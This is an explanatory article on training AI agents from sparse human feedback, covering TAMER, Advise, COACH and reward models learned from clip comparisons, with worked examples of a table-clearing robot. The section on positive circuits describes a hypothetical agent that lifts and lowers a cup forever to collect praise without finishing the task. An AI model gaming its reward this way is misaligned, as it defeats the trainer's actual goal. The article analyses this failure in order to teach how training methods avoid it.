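# Training AI agents from sparse human feedback, and the interfaces that collect it

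## Why human feedback on an agent's behaviour is scarce

An AI agent is a system that observes a situation, acts, and observes the result, over many steps. Examples include a program that plays a video game, a robot arm, and a language model that edits files on a computer. People can train an agent by pressing a button for good or bad, choosing the better of two video clips of its behaviour, taking over the controls, or explaining what went wrong. Researchers study this under names such as interactive reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. With all of these methods, an agent may go through millions of steps, and a person can comment on only a small part of them.

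### A robot that clears a table

A household robot that clears a table after a meal can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of such a robot at a table with dirty utensils, food, a takeaway box and a plastic tub for the dishes. The workspace is so large that the robot has to drive from the box to the tub to finish.

The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. A situation is roughly what the cameras show and how the arm is bent, and an action is a small movement of the arm, gripper or base. The *reward* is a number given at each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. For example, the designer might give a reward of 1 whenever an item lands in the tub and 0 at every other step. A *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much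 later rewards count relative to immediate ones. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Nearly every step earns 0 under this scheme, so the reward alone gives little guidance while the arm is still reaching for a cup. A *value function*, or critic, fills the gap. It is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a situation, or from an action taken in it. If γ is the discount factor and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, the value V(s) of a situation s is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over everything that may happen under the current policy. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define the *advantage* of an action a as

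A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The advantage is how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average in the same situation.

Suppose the robot can grasp a cup by the handle or by the rim. The handle grasp gets the cup into the tub two steps later, while the rim grasp lets the cup slip and earns no reward. The handle grasp is worth 0.81 and the rim grasp 0. If the policy picks each half the time, the situation has a value of 0.405, so the handle grasp has an advantage of 0.405. After some training, the policy picks the handle nine times in ten. The handle grasp is still worth 0.81, but the value of the situation has risen to 0.729, so the grasp's advantage has shrunk to 0.081.

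Current robots use these quantities directly. In *π∗0.6*, a report from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a value function to predict how many steps a robot still needed to finish its task. The function's value fell when the robot made a mistake.

### Goals that people recognise but cannot write down

All of this assumes a reward function, and the one above is poor. A robot that hurls plates into the tub gets the same reward as one that sets them down. So does a robot that clears away a guest's half-eaten dinner, or the car keys. The designer can add a term for noise and another for unfinished food, but will then find that something else is missing. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes a similar process: designers have to foresee every obstacle and settle every trade-off between goals,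 so they alternate between testing a reward function and repairing it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table as one of its opening examples. It is not clear how to write a reward for this task as a function of the robot's sensors, yet almost anybody can look at a table and see whether the robot has cleared it properly.

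OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a small comparison between a hand-written formula and human feedback. The researchers spent two hours writing a formula to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The formula multiplied backward rotation by weighted terms for height, motor activity and backward movement. It worked, but they found the result much less elegant than the flip that another agent learned from about 900 human choices between clips, which took less than an hour to give. The researchers wrote the formula, gave the feedback and judged the elegance themselves, so the comparison is only illustrative.

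A person can sometimes demonstrate a behaviour instead of writing a formula for it, but may be unable to control a body with many joints and an inhuman shape. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who can give useful feedback without being able to perform at the athlete's level. A table-clearing robot is easier because an operator can control it remotely, but the demonstrations may contain few of the mistakes that the robot will later make by itself. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, compared further demonstrations with corrections on eight simulated and real tasks, such as packing books and preparing breakfast. Policies trained on an initial set of demonstrations succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. A hundred further demonstrations raised the average to 58.3%, while a hundred runs in which a person stepped in to correct the robot raised it to 93.9%.

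Human judgements of behaviour can also replace the missing formula. A *reward model* is trained to predict those judgements, and its output serves as the reward. After people have judged a few hundred clips of table clearing, such a model can score a clip that nobody has watched.

### Four kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines the two simplest kinds of feedback. A rating assigns a number to a piece of behaviour, such as −1 or 1, or a score from 1 to 10. A comparison ranks two pieces of behaviour and allows ties. Ratings are a form of *evaluative feedback*, which indicates how good the behaviour was but not what would have been better.

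In an *intervention*, a trainer takes over the controls while the agent is acting. The trainer's movements show what to do instead, and the timing of the takeover also provides information. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) draws comparisons from both. It compares the correction with the behaviour it replaced, and compares earlier and later stretches of the robot's behaviour before the takeover.

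Verbal corrections range from hints to instructions. The experiments in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) compare a short correction, "Move closer to the cup", with longer ones that add a direction. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), spoken corrections change the robot's behaviour immediately and later serve as training data.

| Kind | What the person does | Roughly how long it takes | What the agent can learn from it |
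|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad signal | Presses a button or moves a slider while watching | Perhaps a second per signal, plus continuous watching | How good recent behaviour was |
| Comparison | Watches two clips and picks the better, or calls a tie | 3 to 5 seconds for clips of 1 to 2 seconds, among Christiano and colleagues' contractors | Which of the two is better; both may be bad |
| Intervention | Takes the controls, repairs the situation, hands back | About 3 to 8 seconds of steering in a 23-second task, for Ai and colleagues' operators, plus continuous watching | What to do instead, and that the behaviour just before was going wrong |
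| Verbal correction | Says or types what went wrong | Perhaps a few seconds to say, longer to type | What to change, if the system can interpret the sentence |

The steering times come from three operators who corrected a robot arm as it hung mugs. They held the controls for 12% to 35% of the running time, depending on the operator and the stage of training.

Richer feedback tends to take more effort to give. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies demonstrations and descriptions as especially demanding. Richer feedback can also be rarer. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish scoring signals from directive ones in the replies that a language-model agent receives. "Thanks, looks good" only scores the agent's last step, while "you should have checked the file first" also gives direction. Every turn that their system judges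 can yield a score, but only some contain a usable correction. The users in their study were simulated. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the best kind of feedback may depend on the task, the person and the agent, and may change as the agent improves.

### The arithmetic of scarcity

In one of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on Enduro, an Atari driving game, to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The agent learned from roughly 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames of play:

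4,000,000 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 3,080

People gave about one answer for every 3,000 frames. Each answer covered two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 65,000 steps. That is at most 1.6% of the play if a frame is one step of the agent, or 6.5% if a frame is one screen image and each step spans four.

If each frame counts as a step, the whole run divides into 80,000 pairs of clips. At four seconds a pair, judging them all would take about 89 hours, compared with an hour and a half for 1,300 pairs. Feedback was even sparser in the same group's standard Atari runs, which used 5,500 answers over 50 million steps, or about one per 9,000 steps. The group estimated that such a run cost about $36 in human labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing. Asking a hundred times as many questions would have made human labour by far the main expense.

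People sometimes give frequent feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 participants teach a simulated kitchen robot called Sophie to bake a cake, using positive and negative messages. Participants sent an average of 0.77 messages per action, and more as the session went on. The task was small, with around 10,000 possible states, and the agent moved slowly enough for a person to follow. OpenAI's backflipping robot, by contrast, went through about 70 hours of simulated experience for less than an hour of human work. Much of the scarcity therefore comes from how much experience the agent needs and how fast a computer can generate it.

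A physical robot cannot run faster than real time, so a trainer could in principle watch everything it does, but this would require the trainer's continuous attention. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only the time their operators spent at the controls, although the operators supervised throughout.

For deployed agents, the limit is that users have their own work to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on the use of Claude Code, a coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. New users interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. If that share holds for experienced users, they gave this kind of feedback during about 3% of turns. These figures exclude feedback that users typed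 after a turn ended.

### From shaping to deployed agents

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi name Cobot, a software agent of the early 2000s, as one of the first systems of this kind; many users together created its reward function. Sophie's kitchen followed in 2006, and TAMER, a method that learns to predict a trainer's approval, in 2009. This way of teaching, which researchers called interactive shaping, mostly involved one person, one agent and a simple task. Other groups trained agents from comparisons, but they typically compared whole runs in simple settings. The 2017 work used short clips and deep neural networks. It gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as its closest predecessors for less than ten times the human effort, and it made the reward model the standard way to get more training from a small number of answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language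 Models from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to text, and methods derived from it helped to train ChatGPT.

By 2025 developers were training agents on feedback from actual use. In September of that year Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described how the software company Cursor trains its code-suggestion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. Amin and colleagues improved robots using success and failure labels and human takeovers, on tasks that included folding laundry in real homes. In 2026 *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported that Cursor was using user responses to train new versions of its coding agent as often as every five hours. Despite this volume, they expect feedback on agents that work unattended for hours to be "less frequent but also crisper", since the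 user judges a finished piece of work.

### What a method has to settle

Suppose a trainer presses "good" just after the robot takes the cup by its handle. Under the reward scheme above, that grasp has an immediate reward of 0, a value of 0.81, and an advantage of 0.405 early in training and 0.081 later. The press could stand for any of these numbers, and Zhang and colleagues sort methods by which one each method assumes. The trainer may also mean something that none of these numbers covers. In Sophie's kitchen, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next.

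The trainer's press can also come late, when the robot is already reaching for a plate. Working out which earlier actions a signal was about is called *credit assignment*. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that the signal may concern a single moment or everything the agent has done for a while. Comparisons have the same problem, because a trainer who prefers one clip has not marked which of its 25 steps made it better.

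With one human answer per 3,000 frames, the agent has to learn nearly all of its behaviour from answers about other situations. Approval for clearing one cup should extend to glasses, bowls, and the same cup in evening light, but approval for dropping a paper cup in the bin should not extend to a china one. A single press does not distinguish these cases, so the training method needs built-in assumptions about which situations are alike.

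Finally, somebody has to decide when the next answer is worth a person's time. OpenAI's system asked about the pairs of clips on which its reward model was least certain, but Christiano and colleagues found that choosing questions this way made performance worse on some tasks. When the trainer decides instead, as with interventions, the agent receives no answer while the trainer does nothing, and the trainer may have been satisfied or looking at something else.

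## Learning from signals of approval and disapproval

Researchers have proposed three main ways to interpret a trainer's "good" or "bad" signals. TAMER (2008) learns to predict the signal and picks the action with the highest predicted value. Advise (2013), a form of policy shaping, counts signals as evidence of whether an action is right. COACH (2017) treats each signal as an advantage, so "good" means the action was better than what the agent usually does.

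### TAMER: predicting the signal

The name is short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, started from the idea that a trainer has a function H(s, a) in mind, the approval that action a deserves in situation s. The agent keeps an estimate of this function, written Ĥ, and repeats a short cycle:

1. It computes Ĥ(s, a) for every available action and takes the action with the highest value.
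2. If the trainer responds with a signal h, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a).
3. It adjusts the weights of its model in proportion to the error, multiplied by a constant called the step size.
4. If the trainer does not respond, it leaves the model alone.

Suppose the table-clearing robot predicts an approval of 0.3 for grasping a cup by the rim and 0.2 for grasping it by the handle. It grasps the rim, and the trainer sends −1. With a step size of 0.5 and a separate weight for each grasp, the new prediction for the rim is 0.3 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.3) = −0.35, so the robot tries the handle next time. Disapproval makes the agent explore, and Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found that their agents needed no other way to explore. This relies on the trainer knowing which actions are good. Once the handle grasp earns approval, the robot will not try a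 third kind of grasp that the trainer has never thought of.

The model scores an action by its features, so one signal also changes the predictions for similar actions. In the 2008 Tetris program, the features described how a placement would change the board, such as the height of each column and the number of covered holes. Disapproval of a placement that covered a hole lowered the predictions for hole-covering placements anywhere on the board.

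Ordinary reinforcement learning would add up all the approval that might follow an action, but TAMER counts only the next signal, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the action's consequences. On this assumption, a trainer approves of grasping the cup by its handle because that will get the cup into the tub.

### Why adding up praise fails

Now suppose that the designer does treat each press as ordinary reward. The trainer sends +1 whenever the robot lifts a cup and stays silent when it puts the cup back on the table. Both responses are sensible. But a robot that lifts and lowers the same cup for ever earns an average of 0.5 per step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 this is worth

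0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 50.

If the trainer gives a one-time reward of 5 for clearing the table and the session then ends, the robot does better by never clearing it. Praise for ten more dishes along the way would raise the value of finishing to at most 15.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of positive circuits. They observed that trainers tend to give more positive than negative signals, and they trace the problem to this bias. If a trainer scolded the robot every time it put a cup back, the robot would gain little from repeating the cycle, since the +1 and the −1 would roughly cancel.

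Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the problem, without naming it, by using low discount factors. Knox and Stone found factors of 0.7 to 0.9 in most earlier work with human trainers, whereas programmed rewards rarely come with a factor below 0.9. The one project that used 0.99 had steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead was discounted to 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 of its value. But a lower factor helps only near the goal. At 0.75, the cup loop is worth 2, which is less than an immediate goal reward of 5. If the goal is ten steps away and the trainer says nothing in between, the goal reward shrinks to 5 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.28, which is less than the loop is worth.

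TAMER corresponds to a discount factor of 0, so the robot compares only the predicted approval for each possible next action and does not count the 50 points of future praise. With the cup in its gripper, it can carry the cup to the tub or put it back. The trainer has praised the first action and ignored the second, so the robot carries the cup to the tub.

The drawback is that the trainer must do all the looking ahead. If the trainer says "good" only when the table is clear, TAMER has no approval to predict for the earlier steps. Knox and Stone therefore looked for a safe way to take future approval into account, and their solution was to remove the task's ending. If a cleared table leads straight to another dirty one, the agent can keep earning praise after it finishes. Suppose clearing a table takes ten steps, with +1 for each of the first nine and +5 for the last. Clearing table after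 table then earns an average of 1.4 per step, compared with 0.5 for lifting and lowering a cup. With tasks set up this way, their algorithm VI-TAMER was the first to learn successfully from human reward while valuing the future. It recomputed the value of every possible situation, which is practical only in small tasks. When they updated mainly the situations near the agent, as larger tasks would require, the bias towards praise caused problems even without an ending.

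A designer who also has a task reward may want to add human signals to it as a bonus. By a classical result, a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals the discounted change in some fixed score of the situation. Bahrpeyma (2026) starts from this guarantee in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a cup scores 1 in the gripper and 0 on the table. At a discount factor of 0.99, lifting the cup earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and putting it back earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. The second amount comes a step later and counts as −0.99, so the loop earns nothing. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues point out in *Policy Shaping* that people's signals are too infrequent and inconsistent to meet the condition.

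Knox and Stone tried eight ways of combining human signals with a task reward, under the name TAMER+RL. Two of them, action biasing and control sharing, gave consistently good results. In action biasing, the agent learns action values Q from the task reward alone, and at the moment of choice it takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + B(s, a) × H(s, a),

where H is the value of the human feedback and the weight B rises with each signal and then decays. In control sharing, the agent follows the human feedback outright with a probability that fades in the same way. Both methods use praise to choose the current action and keep it out of the sum over future steps, so it cannot pile up in a loop.

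### Advise: counting signals as evidence

With Advise, the agent ignores how strongly a trainer approves and only counts. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right action, but that each signal agrees with this knowledge only with probability C, the trainer's consistency. Let Δ be the number of positive signals minus the number of negative ones that an action has received in a given situation. The probability that the action is right is then

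C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If a trainer's signals are correct with probability C, then by Bayes' rule each positive signal multiplies the odds that the action is right by C ÷ (1 − C), and each negative signal divides them by the same factor. For a trainer with C = 0.8, the factor is 4, so two positive signals raise even odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. With C = 0.55, the factor is only 1.22, and the agent needs 14 more positive signals than negative ones to become equally sure. With C = 0.5, the signals carry no information, and the probability stays at one half.

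If only one action can be right in each situation, signals about one action are also evidence about the others. Suppose the handle grasp has received two positive signals and the rim grasp one negative signal. All three signals support the handle grasp, so with C = 0.8 the odds in its favour are 4³ = 64 to 1.

The agent also learns from a task reward and uses this experience to estimate the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the trainer's feedback and rescales the results to add up to 1. If experience gives the handle grasp a probability of 0.3 and two positive signals give it 0.94, the combined probability is about 0.87. The agent relies on experience alone in situations where the trainer has given no feedback.

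Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on very small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer so that they could choose how often it responded and how often it was wrong. When the trainer responded to every action without error, Advise improved on an agent without feedback by 0.77 of the maximum score in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. With action biasing, the gains were 0.58 and 0.16. When the trainer responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, action biasing did better in Pac-Man (0.25 against 0.13), but Advise did better in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09).

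These tests favour the formula because the simulated trainer made random, independent errors, as the formula assumes. A person who wrongly believes that cups should go by the rim repeats the same mistake. After ten of these mistaken presses, an agent that assumes C = 0.8 calculates odds of about a million to one in favour of the rim.

### COACH: treating the signal as an advantage

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, objected that both TAMER and Advise take a trainer's signals to be independent of how the agent currently behaves. Their method, whose full name is Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, builds on a standard technique for adjusting a policy directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an actor-critic method makes an action more likely if its estimated advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The estimate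 comes from a learned value function, the critic. In COACH, the trainer takes the critic's place:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, α is the step size, f is the trainer's signal, and π(a | s) is the probability of the action the agent took. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in θ that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest.

Take a policy with two actions, the handle grasp and the rim grasp, and give each a preference score, θ₁ and θ₂. A *softmax* policy turns the scores into probabilities, and with two actions the probability of the handle grasp is

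p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂)).

The gradient for the handle grasp is 1 − p for its own score and −(1 − p) for the other. With a step size of 1, a signal of +1 after a handle grasp therefore widens the gap between the scores by 2(1 − p). If p is 0.5, the gap grows from 0 to 1, and p rises to 0.73. If p is 0.9, the gap grows only from 2.197 to 2.397, and p rises to 0.917. The same signal has a much larger effect on a rare action. If the policy picks the rim grasp with probability 0.1, a signal of +1 after that grasp raises its probability to 0.40.

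An advantage also shrinks as the agent improves. In the earlier example, the advantage of the handle grasp fell from 0.405 to 0.081. A trainer whose signals follow the advantage can therefore praise a new behaviour warmly and then gradually stop, and the policy will keep what it has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues list two other habits of animal trainers that fit an advantage: giving larger signals for larger improvements, and rewarding a half-right behaviour at first but punishing it once the learner can do better.

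The small updates near certainty make a strong preference slow to reverse. If the policy picks the rim grasp with a probability of 0.999, one −1 narrows the gap by only 0.002, and it takes about 500 disapprovals to bring the two grasps back to even odds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) saw COACH agents lock into repeating a single action in this way, and no amount of feedback got them out. Their version, Deep COACH, adds a term to the update that keeps the probabilities from becoming too unequal.

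### Whether signals depend on the agent's current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues tested their objection on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They learned at the start whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and they saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels such as scolding and treats.

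The researchers had scripted the dog's walks. In the first two, it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the group. In the third, it always took the alright route. The researchers compared the groups on the first step of this third walk, which was the same for everyone.

| Dog's first two walks | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
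| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to reward the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and to punish it otherwise. Feedback from the group with the bad dog differed significantly from that of each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. A fixed function H(s, a) cannot produce this pattern, because all three groups judged the same action in the same situation.

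The ratings do not exactly match an advantage either. A dog that takes its usual route has an advantage of about zero, yet participants with the alright dog punished it for behaving as before. They may have been losing patience, or comparing the dog with the ideal route as well as with its past. The result also comes from one step of one simple task, and participants had heard a label for the dog's ability before they began. The experiment gives good evidence that signals depend on the agent's behaviour, but weaker evidence for the formula that COACH uses.

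If people do praise improvement, the other two methods will misinterpret their feedback. An agent that uses Advise counts praise for the detour as evidence that the detour is right, and it needs later disapproval to cancel this out. Knox and Stone had expected trainers to raise their standards over time, which is why TAMER keeps adjusting its model to recent signals. But this adjustment can make the agent less likely to repeat an action that was just praised. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a robot to stay still in front of a ball, pressing the reward button repeatedly in quick succession. Later they rewarded it once for staying still, and it drove off. For example, the robot might predict an approval of 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A single +1 for staying would be lower than predicted, and with a step size of 0.6 the prediction would drop to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) =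 2.6, below the prediction for driving forward. In COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

COACH has its own weakness when the signals are not advantages. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered three signals a trainer might send: the immediate reward of an action, a 1 or 0 for whether it matches what the trainer would have done, or its advantage. They concluded that COACH should settle on a good policy with advantages but may settle on a poor one with the other two, because it has no discount factor. In their example, an agent can go left for a reward of 4 and then 10, or right for a reward of 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor of γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right 10, so right is better when γ is below 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left.

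Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start of the episode. They proved that it converges with all three kinds of signal, though in general only to a policy that small changes cannot improve. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH did well with each kind. TAMER did badly when the signals were immediate rewards, as expected, because it relies on the trainer to take later consequences into account. The practical importance of this case is uncertain, because Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people do not typically give immediate rewards, and it seems more likely that a trainer would simply mark actions right or wrong.

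### Signals that arrive late

A Tetris agent that places at most one piece per second gives the trainer time to judge each placement separately, but in most tasks the agent acts more often. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and the trainer's response at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds takes 6 to 24 more actions before the response arrives.

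In 2009, Knox and Stone handled the delay in trainers' responses by modelling it as a probability distribution. Each recent step gets credit in proportion to the probability that the signal was about it. In their Mountain Car task, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed that a signal was equally likely to concern any moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit because it is too recent for the trainer to have reacted to it. The step before it lasted from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago and overlaps the window by 0.10 seconds, so it gets 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 25% of the credit. The two steps before that get 37.5% each. The program then compares the signal with its prediction for this weighted mixture of steps.

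*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a much longer window for the Atari game Bowling, from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the signal. At about 20 steps per second, one signal applied to some 76 steps. Trainers sent a signal about every 25 steps, so a typical step fell within the windows of three signals. The agent fits its prediction for each step to all of them, with weights that depend on how much each window overlaps the step. This works if the trainer's opinion changes slowly. In a later comparison in Minecraft, Arumugam and colleagues found that overlapping windows could leave a Deep TAMER agent turning left and right in a loop, because signals meant for one turn also counted towards the opposite one.

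COACH applies each signal to past actions using an *eligibility trace*, a running record of those actions' gradients. At every step, the program multiplies the record by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds the newest gradient. When a signal arrives, the program multiplies the whole record by it, so the signal affects recent actions most. The record leaves out the last few steps to allow for the person's reaction time.

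| Method and task | Time per step | Which steps a signal affects |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER, Mountain Car | About 0.15 s | Those 0.2 to 0.6 s earlier, evenly |
| Deep TAMER, Bowling | About 0.05 s | Those 0.2 to 4 s earlier, evenly |
| COACH, mobile robot | 0.033 s | Those at least 0.2 s earlier; credit halves every 0.45 s |
| Deep COACH, Minecraft | Just over 1 s | Up to ten steps; each counts 35% as much as the next |

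On the robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for signals of +1 and −1. Another button gave a signal of +4 with λ = 0.9999. Credit from this signal takes almost four minutes to halve, so the trainer could use it to praise a whole sequence of behaviour. The trainer could therefore choose how far back a signal reached, which none of the fixed windows allow.

### What silence may mean

The trainer gives no feedback on most steps, and an agent using TAMER or COACH then learns nothing. Knox and Stone justify this by noting that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have left, satisfied with the result. In COACH, silence can also naturally be interpreted as an advantage of zero, meaning that the agent did about as well as usual.

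An agent that knows a trainer's habits can learn from the trainer's silence. Suppose a trainer praises 20% of right actions, scolds 80% of wrong ones, and otherwise stays silent. A right action then meets silence 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If the agent initially considers an action equally likely to be right or wrong, silence raises the probability that it was right to 0.8. With a trainer who praises 80% of right actions and scolds 20% of wrong ones, silence lowers that probability to 0.2. Silence is weaker evidence when the trainer isn't always watching. If the first trainer looks away half the time, right actions meet silence 90% of the time and wrong ones 60%, so silence raises the probability only to 0.6.

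The SABL algorithm, by Loftin and colleagues, takes this approach. MacGlashan and colleagues describe it as a probabilistic model like Advise, with additional learnable parameters for how often a trainer gives explicit praise or disapproval. *Newtonian Action Advice* cites another attempt, a 2015 study by Cederborg and colleagues of how an agent that uses policy shaping should interpret silence.

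Trainers' habits change during training, which makes any such model harder to fit. In the 2008 Tetris sessions, total feedback rose until the third game and then dropped steeply, although the games stayed about the same length. Most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not get any better. An agent that treated their silence as approval would have been wrong, since it still cleared far fewer lines than the best programs. A later section on questions and trainers' workload covers the literature on how often trainers respond.

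### Results and successors

Nine people, four of them without any background in computer science, trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. Most programs that learned from the game's own score improved far more slowly at first. Knox and Stone found only one that came close so early, a version of a program by Ramon and Driessens. It cleared about 42 lines in its third game but had lost the skill by the fifth, and its developers rejected it. The version they kept cleared 5 lines in the third game and needed about 120 games to reach 50. The best programs eventually did much better than the TAMER agents, and one cleared over 586,000 lines after 3,000 games. Knox and Stone suspect that the agents trained with human signals stopped improving at a lower level largely because their updates were small and fixed in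 size.

Nineteen people trained agents on Mountain Car. Over the first five attempts, these agents did better on average than a well-tuned program without a trainer, but the program then caught up. The five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the program.

The original TAMER needed hand-made features. In 2017, Warnell and colleagues replaced them with a neural network that worked from screen images. Most of the network learned beforehand, without human feedback, to compress two images of the game into 100 numbers, so only a small part had to learn the trainer's judgements. The agent also stored every signal and learned from the stored signals again every ten steps, so each one contributed to many updates. Nine people trained agents to play Bowling for 15 minutes each, after a ten-minute practice session. The average agent outscored the average trainer after seven minutes, and six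 of the nine trainers ended with an agent that bowled better than they did. Five people who used the original TAMER on the same images made no progress. Several deep reinforcement learning programs of the time scored only 35 to 70 out of 270, even after days of training. Bowling suits live feedback because the player only chooses where to release the ball and when to make it spin, and a trainer can soon see whether the choice was good.

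MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a pink ball and backing away from it. For one behaviour, the trainer used luring, a technique from animal training. The robot had already learned to follow the ball, so the trainer used it to lead the robot to a cylinder and then pressed the +4 button. The robot then went to the cylinder by itself. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that combined several parts. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the demonstration shows what the method can do with an expert but is little evidence of how well it would work for ordinary users.

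Deep COACH extended COACH to raw images in 2019. It stored short stretches of behaviour that ended in a signal and reused them, as Deep TAMER had done with single signals. Two of the researchers trained agents in Minecraft to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, with fewer than 100 signals in 10 to 15 minutes. Most of the early signals were negative, and the trainers gave fewer as the agent improved. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed many more signals before its behaviour began to change, and it stopped often while patrolling. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with other trainers for future work.

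Policy shaping also has a neural version. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a network to estimate whether an action is right from a trainer's yes-or-no signals, and combined its output with an ordinary learning algorithm. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average. GUIDE, a more recent system for continuous live feedback, also trains a stand-in for the trainer, which is described in the section on getting more learning out of each answer.

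After Christiano and colleagues' work in 2017, comparisons and reward models, rather than live signals, became the usual way to train large models. Warnell and colleagues noted at the time that the comparison method needed a simulator and around ten million steps of experience during training, while Deep TAMER ran in real time on a laptop. But somebody has to watch a Deep TAMER agent as it acts, whereas people can judge stored clips at any time. Reward models keep TAMER's central idea of learning to predict human judgement, but the agent then maximises the sum of these predictions over future steps, which TAMER deliberately did not do.

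## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

Most later work on comparisons builds on the method Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, keeping its overall design and the formula that turns people's choices between clips into rewards.

### Three processes at once

Three processes run side by side, each feeding the next:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the current reward model predicts.
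2. A program cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from this behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on the answers so far, and the agent switches to the updated model.

Because the reward model keeps changing, the group chose learning algorithms that cope with a changing reward. They requested comparisons most often at the start. On simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed the random movements of an untrained agent, and the rate of requests had halved after two million frames.

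The robots' reward model was a small neural network that took one observation and one action and returned a number. The Atari version took four successive screen images. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the model could not learn to read it.

### From choices to rewards

Nobody tells the reward model what number a step deserves. It has to work backwards from people's choices, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is

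P = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

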